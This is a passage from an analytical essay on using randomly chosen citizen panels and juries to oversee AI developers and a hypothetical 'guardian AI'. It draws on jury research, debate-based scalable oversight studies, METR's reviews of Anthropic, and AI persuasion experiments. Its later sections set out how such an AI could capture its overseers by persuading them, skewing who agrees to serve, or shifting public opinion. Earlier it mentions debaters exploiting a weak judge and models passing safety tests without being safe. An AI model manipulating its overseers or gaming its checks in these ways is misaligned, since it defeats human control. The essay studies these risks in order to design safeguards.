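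Experiments can measure understanding directly. In 2011 Valerie Hans, one of Eisenberg's co-authors, and several colleagues showed 480 people from a jury pool a recorded mock trial. Experts testified about mitochondrial DNA, which can rule a suspect out but can't identify one person, because relatives on the mother's side share it. Most participants understood the testimony moderately well, although some made mistakes about what a match implied. People with more education and more science and mathematics courses did better.

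Length is a further problem in financial trials. In 2005 a London fraud trial over contracts for the Underground's Jubilee Line collapsed after 21 months without a verdict. The legal psychologist Sally Lloyd-Bostock interviewed the jurors and found that they had followed the evidence well, and that the trial's length and constant interruptions had done more damage than its difficulty. Nobody can say whether the jury would have reached a sound verdict.

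Modern jurors also discuss the evidence with each other, which Athenian jurors did not. *Jury Research in America*, an older review, reports that individuals find it very hard to remember large amounts of evidence and that discussion improves their collective recall. But most jurors do not change their minds during deliberation, and the side with a majority on the first ballot wins about 90% of the time. A jury's verdict therefore depends largely on what its members think before deliberation begins.

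### When a crowd beats an expert

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed in 1785 why such a vote can be more reliable than the people casting it. Suppose each member of a panel has the same chance *p* of being right on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent. If *p* is above 50%, the majority is more likely to be right than any one member, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the panel grows. If *p* is below 50%, that chance approaches zero. The same binomial sum gives the chance of a captured majority when *p* is each member's chance of being captured.

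| Each member's chance of being right | Panel of 11 | Panel of 101 | Panel of 501 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 37% | 16% | 1% |
| 51% | 53% | 58% | 67% |
| 55% | 63% | 84% | 99% |
| 60% | 75% | 98% | over 99.9% |

An expert who is right 90% of the time would easily outperform 11 people who are each right 55% of the time. It would take about 163 such people to match the expert, and a panel of 501 would do clearly better, with a 98.8% chance of being right. A panel of 11 could match the expert only if each member were right about 68% of the time.

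These results depend heavily on members making their errors independently. Suppose one question in five comes with a misleading argument that lowers everybody's chance of being right to 40%. On the other questions the chance is 58.75%, so each person is still right 55% of the time overall. A panel of 501 gets almost all the ordinary questions right and almost all the misleading ones wrong, so it is right only about 80% of the time. That is worse than the expert, and adding thousands more members would not help. This happens even though the correlation between any two members' answers is only about 0.02.

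Jurors regularly make errors of this kind because they all hear the same lawyers and witnesses. For example, a prosecutor may argue that only one person in 1,000 has the defendant's DNA profile, so the defendant is 99.9% certain to be guilty. In a city of 100,000 people, about 100 would match, and without other evidence the defendant is only one of them. If one juror misses this error, others probably will too. An AI would likewise need only one argument that misled slightly more than half of a large panel.

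### Does diversity beat ability?

Some defenders of sortition rely on the stronger claim that a diverse group can outperform a group of the most able individuals. This claim comes from a 2004 paper by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page. The political theorist Hélène Landemore later used it to argue for including ordinary citizens in political decisions.

Hong and Page simulated people searching for the highest value on a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random value. Every searcher had three step lengths, such as 2, 7 and 11, and tried each in turn, moving whenever a step led to a higher value and stopping when none did. In a group, the next searcher continued from where the last one stopped. Ten randomly chosen searchers reached a value of about 94.5 out of 100 on average, compared with 92.6 for the ten who had done best alone. The best searchers used similar steps, so they tended to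 get stuck at the same points.

The paper also proves that a random group will almost certainly outperform a group of the best individuals if the population and the groups are large enough. The theorem assumes that no searcher always finds the best answer alone and that, whenever one is stuck at a worse answer, someone else in the population can improve on it.

In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that the theorem follows almost trivially from its assumptions. Its population contains many copies of each type of searcher, so the "best" group consists of copies of one searcher, who is assumed to get stuck sometimes. A large random group contains every type, and the theorem assumes that such a group never gets stuck. Comparing the two groups reveals little about real experts, who differ from one another. The objection applies less to the simulation, but the simulation shows only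 that diversity can outweigh ability in one artificial task.

A more important difficulty for oversight is that jurors, and overseers of a guardian AI, often can't tell which of two answers is better. The searchers in Hong and Page's model always recognise a better answer when they reach it, though they may not find the best one. Adding more kinds of people does not by itself give jurors or overseers a way to check.

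### How lawyers shape a jury

In the United States, judges and lawyers question randomly drawn candidates before a jury is seated. The judge removes anyone who is plainly biased, such as a relative of the defendant. Each side may then use a limited number of peremptory challenges to remove people without giving a reason. The questioning can make a jury more impartial, but the challenges let interested parties influence its membership.

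Peremptory challenges, which let lawyers remove candidates without giving a reason, can greatly change a jury's makeup. In most US federal trials for serious crimes, the defence can make ten of these challenges and the prosecution six, so a court needs 28 candidates to be sure of seating 12 jurors. Suppose 20% of the population distrusts police testimony. A jury of 12 drawn at random has only a 7% chance of including none of these people. But there is a 68% chance that six or fewer of the 28 candidates are among them, and the prosecution can then remove them all if it can identify them. Because federal verdicts must be unanimous, a single juror can prevent a conviction, and the prosecution will often have removed everyone likely to do so.

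Lawyers have often based such guesses on race. The US Supreme Court banned race-based challenges by prosecutors in 1986, but lawyers could usually offer another explanation. Mississippi tried Curtis Flowers six times for the same murders, and across those trials the prosecution removed 41 of the 42 black prospective jurors it could have removed. The Supreme Court overturned the last conviction in 2019. England took peremptory challenges away from defendants in 1988, and Arizona abolished them in 2022.

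Courts have also screened jurors for competence. For centuries England used special juries, often made up of merchants, to decide commercial disputes. New York drew "blue ribbon" juries for difficult criminal cases from a list of people an official had interviewed, and critics complained that these juries were more willing to convict. The mock trial on DNA suggests that selecting better-educated jurors would improve understanding. But officials who judge people's qualifications can also exclude them for their opinions, as they could in the Florentine scrutiny.

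Training all the overseers of a guardian AI after the draw would avoid some of this danger, but whoever designed the training would gain influence. If candidates had to be screened, a test with a fixed pass mark that they knew in advance would leave less room for manipulation than interviews. Letting the AI question candidates or object to them would be worse than a test or interviews, because it could predict their votes far better than any lawyer.

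### Lay people judging AI debates

Experiments with AI advisers come closer to the problem such overseers would face. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, in which people or weaker AI systems supervise AI systems whose work they can't do themselves. In debate, a method OpenAI researchers proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

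The early results were encouraging but limited. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had AI models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges got 88% right, compared with 60% without help. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) objects that most positive findings come from such settings, where the experimenters create the judge's disadvantage by withholding the source. A superintelligence's overseers might have all the documents and still not understand them. In another 2024 study, Zachary Kenton and colleagues used AI judges and found that debate did not consistently help when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

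Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested 68 lay people on factual claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. They gave a first answer, questioned either one adviser or two opposing debaters over three rounds, and answered again. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

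The single adviser did the most harm when it was wrong and the judge had started with the right answer. In 140 such sessions, it talked the judge out of the correct answer about half the time. Judges with mainstream views abandoned correct answers in 23% of all their sessions with one adviser and in 9% of their debates. Even in debates, judges who were more than 80% sure of their answers were wrong more often than their confidence warranted. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that, in an earlier experiment, people made many of their errors with a single adviser because it had obscured the relevant evidence.

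*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) is a larger study that used harder questions and a newer model. The researchers recruited 507 people without relevant expertise and asked them about unfamiliar developments in science and technology, such as "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. They designed the study so that about half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each claim in three turns of at most 100 words.

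| Method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| One judge, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Panel of judges, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate clearly helped, but 57.6% is a poor score on questions with two possible answers. The five human experiments averaged only about 100 judges each, too few to show that one person who has read a debate does better than a coin toss. Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a related claim that the debate had not covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this increase was not statistically significant, so it only weakly supports their view that the benefit carries over.

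The panel result is roughly what Condorcet's theorem predicts. If people who are right 57.6% of the time made independent errors, a majority vote of three would be right 61% of the time and a majority vote of seven 66%. About 70 such people would match an expert who is right 90% of the time. A real panel of 70 would probably do worse, because everyone would read the same debate and could be misled by the same argument.

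Discussion can make this worse. On panels without much diversity, judges who were alone or outnumbered gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones, even though those with correct answers had been more confident. On diverse panels, they gave up wrong answers more readily. This finding supports drawing overseers from a broad pool better than Hong and Page's theorem does, because it comes from people and AI models judging actual arguments.

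The human judges improved from a much lower starting point than the AI judges, though the study's title makes the humans sound better. Without any prompting towards a false belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read debates. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Both were still far more accurate than the human judges. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, AI judges imitating particular kinds of people were also more accurate than the people (78.5% against 70.1%). AI judges could therefore help a panel, provided that the guardian AI could not influence them.

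None of these debaters was a superintelligence, which matters because a 2025 study found that oversight failed more often as the overseen system grew stronger. The study, led by Joshua Engels and described in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), tested oversight in four games and measured ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. With a gap of 400 points, at which the stronger player would win about ten games out of eleven, oversight succeeded 52% of the time in debate and less than 14% in each of the other games. Training could widen the gap. Carro and colleagues mention a 2026 experiment in which debaters trained with a weaker AI judge became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

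If specialists judged such questions with 90% accuracy and captured overseers with 10%, a lay panel with 65% accuracy would be better only if the chance of a manipulated appointment exceeded about 31%. This threshold assumes that specialists are much more accurate than lay people, which is doubtful when the question is whether an advanced AI is safe.

### What specialists with privileged access could conclude

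METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has faced this question. Anthropic, which develops Claude, argued in an August 2026 risk report that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody intended. The report is 186 pages long and also covers automated research and weapons, according to the commentary *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples found only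 in the internal version of the report led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside. A panel that read only the public version would have been too optimistic about the monitoring, however intelligent its members were.

The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

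METR had far more access for a later assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

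Some mistakes in such reports are simple enough for an amateur to find. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic report, noticed that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". Specialists can't yet answer other questions because the science is too new. The AI safety researcher Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control, and that models may have learned to do well on safety tests without being safe.

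A jury usually has an easier task than METR's reviewers, who had to judge a broad prediction from evidence that the company under review had gathered. A jury decides whether one person committed a specific crime, and it hears from two sides with opposing interests. Like Bagg's review juries, randomly chosen overseers would do better with narrow questions, such as whether a guardian AI had taken an action its rules prohibited, and with evidence from someone other than the AI.

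## Proposals for randomly chosen overseers of AI

The strongest case for giving randomly chosen people narrow questions comes from Bagg's work on corruption. Bagg argues that a lottery blocks three ways in which powerful interests capture public bodies. First, they can influence who gets the job, which a fair draw prevents. Second, a regulator may go easy on a firm that could later hire her, but someone drawn for two weeks returns to her old job whatever she decides. Third, career officials tend to defer to expert opinion and think in party terms, so they often overlook the same things. Outsiders may notice when the experts are overconfident.

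All three matter for AI. The people best qualified to check a laboratory are often people it would like to employ, and they may share its assumptions about which risks are serious.

Bagg opposes a parliament chosen by lot, although it would have the same advantages. Laws affect each other and compete for the same money, so members would need years of training, and whoever trained them would gain enormous influence. Such long terms would also let members form factions and build careers. Giving each panel a single issue doesn't solve this, because somebody still has to decide which issues matter most.

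Reviewing a decision is much easier, because the panel can take the law as given and ask whether a particular official broke it. The panel can learn what it needs in days from advocates who openly take opposite sides, so it depends less on a supposedly neutral facilitator.

### The citizen oversight jury

Bagg's main proposal is the citizen oversight jury, which would review administrative rulings much as a trial jury decides a case. Bagg wrote about regulators in general, so the right-hand column below only illustrates how the design might work for AI.

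| | Bagg's design | A version for AI releases |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An appeal by an outside group with standing, or automatic review of large decisions such as major mergers | Automatic review whenever a regulator approves a model above a set level of capability |
| Length | A few days or weeks | The same, before release |
| Service | Compulsory, for people drawn from the whole population | The same |
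| Question | Did officials favour a private interest over a defined public interest? | Did the regulator approve a model that fails the published safety standard? |
| Burden of proof | On the challengers, at a level that varies with the case | On the challengers or the developer |
| Powers | Overturn the decision, or send it to judges, experts or legislators | Block the release, or order another evaluation |

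Compulsory service would stop an interested party from gaining seats just because its supporters accept more readily than other people.

The burden of proof could vary a lot. For a defence contract, Bagg would let lawmakers require proof beyond reasonable doubt that the winner manipulated officials. For a large merger, challengers might only have to show some harm to the public. Jurors wouldn't need to agree on what the public interest is to recognise a clear violation of it. For example, they wouldn't have to know the best way to auction radio frequencies to see that the auctioneer shouldn't take bribes from bidders.

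Bagg's greatest worry is that another body with a veto could obstruct useful reforms. A jury that can stop an AI release adds caution, but one that can overturn a regulator's restrictions gives developers another chance to escape them. The legislature could also write biased rules for the juries. Bagg correctly replies that every oversight body has this problem, but that doesn't reduce the risk for juries.

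Bagg suggests protecting jurors from bribes and threats through anonymity, media blackouts and monitoring after the trial, measures that some courts already use. The argument that oversight juries would work is based largely on the record of trial juries and Athenian audits, and Bagg claims only that oversight juries deserve a test.

### A global assembly on the pace of AI

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI models to be improved more slowly and promised independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same promise within hours. Landemore and Tang (2026) argue in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that such promises won't end the AI race, because each company and government fears that others will carry on. Audrey Tang is Taiwan's cyber ambassador and was its first digital minister.

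They compare the situation to a stag hunt, a standard example in game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them cooperate, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers a share of the stag to a hare, so a hunter leaves only if he expects another to leave.

The comparison shows why trust gets harder as more laboratories join. Suppose a joint slowdown is worth *S* to each of *n* laboratories, racing alone is worth *H*, and slowing down while somebody else races is worth nothing. If a laboratory thinks that each of the others will independently keep its word with probability *p*, it should slow down when

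$$p^{\,n-1} S > H, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \left(\frac{H}{S}\right)^{1/(n-1)}.$$

If the slowdown is worth three times as much as racing, a laboratory with one rival needs to be only 33% confident in that rival, while a laboratory with four needs to be 76% confident in each.

Landemore and Tang conclude that a slowdown needs verification and a witness all sides trust. Evaluators who are hired by the laboratories and apply the laboratories' own risk thresholds can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. They therefore propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the laboratories and national governments.

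This argument works only if every laboratory prefers a joint slowdown to winning the race, because even a perfectly credible witness couldn't persuade a laboratory to stop if it would rather win. The assembly would also have to rely on technical evaluators, since its members couldn't inspect a data centre or a model themselves. It could still help by choosing those evaluators or judging disputes about their findings.

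Bagg's argument suggests splitting the assembly's work. The question of how fast AI should advance resembles those legislatures face, because the answer depends on military risks, medical benefits, jobs and much else. A jury is suited to deciding whether a company has broken an agreed limit.

Landemore described a broader plan for worldwide deliberation a month earlier. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposes three stages:

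1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask people around the world what AI should do and what it should never do. Within months, AI models turn the answers into a draft constitution for AI.
2. People discuss and revise the draft with each other online, with AI facilitators.
3. Countries hold citizens' assemblies and, where possible, referendums. A global assembly, ideally convened by the United Nations, then ratifies, amends or replaces the earlier drafts.

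No court could enforce the result. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners invoke even though many signatories violate it daily. Countries or companies that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or preferential supplies of chips. These penalties could work only if the governments and companies that control the research and chips chose to impose them.

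Landemore, Tang and Andrew Sorota proposed an earlier version of the idea in Fortune (2023). The United Nations would commission the process, but separate groups, including leaders in AI, would design it. Former members of citizens' assemblies would join the governing body. Involving AI leaders in the design would let the industry influence the rules and the agenda before any names were drawn. Permanent seats for former members could also make serving on a panel a way to advance a career, which is one of the incentives Bagg wants a lottery to remove.

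Other groups want to combine a global assembly with local ones. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) included a plan for an independent core assembly, drawn by lot across countries, alongside self-organised community assemblies. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants both community assemblies and global deliberation to be central to international AI governance, and scheduled workshops in September 2026 to design a toolkit for the community assemblies. Community assemblies can reach people whom a single global draw would miss. But without a draw, local organisers largely decide who attends, so the results would be easier to manipulate.

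An opinion poll would be much cheaper than any of this, but Frazier (2026), introducing an interview with Tang in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, argues that polls aren't enough. They show that people want AI regulation, while giving only a rough idea of how people would judge particular proposals.

### What companies and governments have tried

AI companies have consulted the public several times since 2022. The table lists their main consultations and compares them with an assembly in Taiwan.

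| Consultation | Participants | Who organised it | Topic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Meta, with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team | Harassment in virtual reality | Advice to Meta |
| OpenAI, 2023 | A representative sample of 1,000 Americans | OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit | How to govern AI | A report |
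| Anthropic, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | Principles for an AI model | Anthropic trained and tested a model on them |
| Meta, 2023 and 2024 | Over 1,000 people each time | Meta | Chatbots' openness with users, cultural sensitivity and data retention | Advice to Meta |
| Taiwan, 2024 | 447 people drawn by lot | The government | Fraudulent deepfake adverts | A new law |
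| Anthropic, 2025 | Nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries | Anthropic | How people use AI and what they hope for from it | Survey findings |

None of these consultations bound a company. Anthropic's 2023 experiment came closest to giving the public direct influence over a model, and the resulting model was less biased than the standard one in some areas. But Landemore points out that in January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude that a small internal team had written, with input from the model and a few outside experts.

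An AI interviewer carried out the survey of 81,000 people in just one week, in 70 languages. But everyone surveyed already used Claude, so even a sample this large can't show what people who avoid Claude think of it.

In 2023 OpenAI also funded ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to develop ways of consulting the public. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it never led to anything close to what OpenAI's reach could support. The companies chose whom to consult, what to ask and what to do with the answers. They mostly asked how their products should behave, a useful but safe question. The table includes no consultation on whether a company should release a model at all.

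Taiwan's assembly had more effect. Scammers were running adverts that used AI to imitate well-known people such as Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Tang, the government texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what to do about the adverts. Thousands of people volunteered, and a lottery picked 447 who together matched the country's demographics. They met online in 44 groups of about ten, and an AI system combined their proposals the same day. About 85% of members supported the resulting measures, which included making platforms liable for losses from such adverts. Parliament then passed a law with support from several parties.

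Tang also reports that impersonation adverts on Taiwanese social media had fallen by 94% by 2025. The law could well have caused much of this fall, but the figure comes from an organiser of the assembly and doesn't separate the law's effect from other changes. It also provides little evidence of how much the lottery mattered, since legislators might have passed a similar law without one.

The AI system had a limited role in the discussions. According to Tang, it displayed transcripts, summarised what people had said, encouraged quiet members to speak and kept interruptions to five seconds. A proposal left a table only if all ten people could live with it. This requirement works well for finding broadly acceptable rules, but badly for oversight. Suppose 10% of the members belong to an interested party and never accept a restriction on it. They could do little in a majority vote, but if they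 are spread randomly across the tables, about 65% of the tables will have at least one of them and so will never propose the restriction.

Governments elsewhere have consulted citizens' panels on related topics without promising to follow their advice. AiSeek's *Citizens’ panel delivers 23 recommendations on democratic resilience* (2026) reports that about 150 people completed a European panel in November that discussed technology among other topics. Its recommendations will inform the European Commission's work. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* describes Canadian assemblies that recommended a digital regulator and more openness about automated decisions. Contributors to the same essay series warn that online consultations can attract many people but give them no real influence.

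### Which tasks suit a panel drawn by lot?

In these proposals, the most common task for overseers is setting values. One Project's *How to Make AI* calls for assemblies selected by lottery to decide what AI can and can't do. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* argues that experts can tell people what is possible, but only public deliberation can establish what is desirable. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, similarly argues that deciding how much risk to accept requires moral judgement more than technical knowledge, and that an assembly can take its time over the decision.

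Bagg's argument supports the opposite conclusion. A question such as "what should AI never do?" has no fixed limits, and no outside standard shows whether the answer is right, so whoever chooses the examples and drafts the text has a lot of influence. This is especially worrying if AI models do the drafting. Landemore cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 models with surveys from 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's. Having several models debate the draft would leave a record of their disagreements, but a few companies would still control all of them. Having separate organisers run several panels on the same question would be safer, because large differences between the panels' answers would suggest that the organisers had influenced them.

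Approving a release can be a broad or a narrow task. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes parallel juries for safety, economic change, rights and global resources, with a "meta-jury" to settle conflicts between them. If the safety jury had to decide whether a model's benefits justified its risks, it would need to weigh nearly everything the other juries were considering. It would be much better suited to deciding whether a model had met a published threshold. But the jury could then be only as strict as the threshold, so it would do little to constrain a laboratory that wrote its own.

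The burden of proof may matter even more. If the evidence were as ambiguous as much of what METR saw at Anthropic, most verdicts would depend on which side had to prove its case, so whoever wrote that rule would effectively decide them before the jury met.

Checking past conduct, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised or reported an incident on time, fits Bagg's test best. Each of these questions has a fixed standard and two obvious sides. The forum post also describes this kind of review as a natural task for an assembly. Bagg mentions a similar proposal by Gordon Arlen for citizen juries that would investigate and punish tax avoidance by the very rich, so the idea isn't limited to public officials.

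Such juries could also deter misconduct without reviewing every decision. If the fine were ten times the gain, as it was for bribery in ancient Athens, someone who cared only about money would find misconduct unprofitable if the chance of conviction exceeded 10%. Suppose a lottery selects a quarter of a company's safety decisions for review, and juries catch 60% of the violations they examine. The chance of conviction is then 15%, so a tenfold fine would be enough. Deterrence is much less useful against a single violation that could cause a catastrophe, because the penalty would come too late.

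The work of other overseers is harder to reduce to a yes-or-no question. According to Democracy Without Borders, Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas have proposed replacing OpenAI's appointed board members with a citizens' assembly drawn from all over the world, or adding one to the board. This would stop the company's leaders from choosing the people who supervise them. But a board also has to judge strategy, finances and executives, and such open-ended work would make its members depend on company staff.

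The IETF shows that a randomly chosen committee can select leaders, though the committee's members already know the field and spend months on the work. A jury of ordinary citizens could instead decide whether a proposed evaluator has disqualifying ties to a laboratory, a task closer to the Athenian scrutiny. A second lottery could then assign the approved evaluators to laboratories, so that no company could choose its own evaluators.

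### Secrecy, speed and control of the process

Overseers of advanced AI would sometimes have to see information that could help hackers or weapon makers. A small jury is much more likely to keep such information secret than a large assembly. If each member independently has a 1% chance of leaking a secret, a jury of 12 will leak it about 11% of the time, and an assembly of 500 more than 99% of the time. Since overseers don't have to mirror the population, a small jury would be enough to review secret evidence. Security checks on its members would reduce the risk further, but they would let the officials who run them exclude critics.

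*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes recording every hearing, vote and expert briefing in a public ledger, so that outsiders could check whether someone had misled a jury. This is a good rule for ordinary evidence, but it can't be applied to dangerous information. A possible compromise is to publish the reasons for each verdict immediately and release the sensitive records once they are no longer dangerous.

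Some decisions can't wait for a jury, such as when a model is breaking into computer systems and specialists have to work out what is happening and stop it within hours. The forum post suggests that one assembly could decide in advance what officials may do in an emergency, and another could later review whether they kept within those limits. This keeps the public involved without anyone having to draw a panel during a crisis. It works less well for an emergency that nobody foresaw, because the limits may forbid a step that officials need to take.

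The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* raises a different objection. It argues that research on AI and democracy concentrates too much on sortition and deliberation, and should study lasting democratic publics and how they shape collective behaviour. The criticism is partly right about oversight. A jury that disbands after two weeks is hard to corrupt, but it can't check whether a company obeyed the verdict, so a court, a regulator or an organised group of citizens has to do that.

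The companies' control over their own consultations may be the easiest problem to fix in principle. Landemore wants them to run the first stage of a global consultation because no government can reach so many people so quickly. This is a reasonable argument for letting them deliver the questions, but not for letting them write the questions or summarise the answers. An independent body could do both, publish the answers with names removed, and let other researchers repeat the analysis. It could also require each company to say in advance which decisions the result would bind. A company that refused could still hold a consultation, but it would clearly not count as oversight.

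## Would randomly chosen overseers resist a superintelligence?

Most of these proposals concern overseers of companies, officials or AI models of roughly present-day ability. Suppose instead that a group of countries entrusts its protection from catastrophe to a guardian AI. Once a year, a lottery picks a panel of 501 from the countries' one billion adults. The panel decides by majority vote whether to renew the AI's powers for another year or let them lapse, and it can suspend the AI at any time.

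An AI that wanted a friendly panel could try to get particular people chosen, influence the people the lottery has picked, or change what the whole population thinks. A sound draw stops it from choosing members. Short terms, large panels and isolation make members harder to influence, although an AI can talk to everyone at once with little effort. The lottery gives no protection if the AI changes the whole population's views, because a large random panel will share them.

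### What the lottery blocks and what it leaves open

| Entry point | What the lottery blocks | What it leaves open | A safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Nothing | Officials may ask the AI how to reform the panel | Fix the rules before the AI takes office, and require a referendum to change them |
| Pool | Hand-picking, if the pool includes every adult | Errors in the register, and the opinions of the people on it | Local offices publish paper lists that residents can check |
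| Willingness to serve | Nothing, if people may decline | The AI's sympathisers may accept more often | Compulsory service with few exemptions |
| Draw | The choice of particular people | Faulty or dishonest equipment | A public draw that anyone can check |
| Screening | Nothing | Background checks or scores that the AI supplies | A short test with a fixed pass mark, which people run |
| Information | Coaching of future members, since nobody knows who they are | Almost everything members learn once they serve | Several sources that don't depend on the AI |
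| Agenda | Nothing | The choice, order and wording of questions | A fixed list of yearly questions, to which any 50 members can add |
| Use of the verdict | Nothing | Delay until the panel disbands | Powers that lapse unless the panel renews them |

The lottery protects the draw from manipulation, and the pool is hard to stack because it includes everyone. The rest of the process depends on other rules, which people can weaken or repeal. The most useful of these may be a rule that the AI's powers lapse unless the panel renews them, because the AI then gains nothing from delay. But if the panel failed to meet, everyone would lose the AI's protection.

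Voluntary service would be especially risky. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to people in Britain for about seven minutes about a real petition. In two experiments with 14,779 people, these conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points, compared with talking to an AI about something neutral. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause.

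Suppose 40% of the population sympathises with the guardian AI, and 35% of people normally agree to serve. If the AI raised acceptance among its sympathisers by 19.7 percentage points, they would make up 51% of those willing to serve and would win a majority on the panel about two times in three. The real effect would probably be smaller, because a year on a panel is a far bigger commitment than a signature. If service were compulsory, the AI could not skew the panel this way, and its sympathisers' chance of a majority would be below one in 100,000.

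### How well AI already persuades

Once the names are public, the AI can identify the people it has to convince. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well current models persuade people, with 76,977 participants in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with one of 19 AI models, and rated it again. The average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group. The paper estimates that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

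The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. The training and instructions that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across 18,978 conversations, AI models were more persuasive than ordinary people, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and elite debaters who included four world champions. The debaters chose the topics and were paid to research them, but the AI still moved opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt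 their partner had lied barely depended on how much of what they heard was inaccurate.

Conversations with AI can also persuade people more than conventional campaigning does. In one experiment in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), AI conversations raised support for letting immigrants without legal status pay lower college fees by about 20 percentage points, compared with about 14 for a campaign video. The study covered 19,145 people and seven models, and some models were clearly more persuasive than others.

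These effects fade. In the 2025 study, 36–42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the comparison with debaters and canvassers, the researchers contacted 2,782 participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

A waiting period between the panel's last contact with the AI and its vote could weaken the AI's influence. But members would also forget some true and important things they had learned. The period would have to last months, and it would do little if members kept consulting the AI at home.

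Limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies looks more practical. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it lost its advantage over debaters who had trained against it. The panel's rules could allow the AI only short written statements, delivered no faster than a human witness could speak. This would reduce a present-day model to the level of a champion debater, but a superintelligence might be much more persuasive with the same fifty words.

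Warning overseers that an AI will try to persuade them might not help much. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of whether AI can talk people out of conspiracy theories, some participants received this warning. Their belief in the theories still fell by 9.1 points, which was not reliably less than the fall among participants who weren't warned.

None of these models was a superintelligence, and there are reasons to doubt that persuasion will grow as fast as other abilities. In the 2025 study, training a model with ten times as much computing power added only about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect, and there may be psychological limits to how far people can be persuaded. The participants were also paid, and few people would choose to discuss politics with a machine for a quarter of an hour.

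But the experiments tested a single conversation with a stranger. The guardian AI would have a year with each panel, and many members would have relied on its advice for much of their lives. If it had already prevented a disaster, they would also have good reason to listen to it. Repeated contact with a trusted adviser could easily matter more than persuasive skill. So the experiments show that influence over a panel is already a problem, but we can't infer from them how much stronger that influence would become.

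### When the population changes its mind

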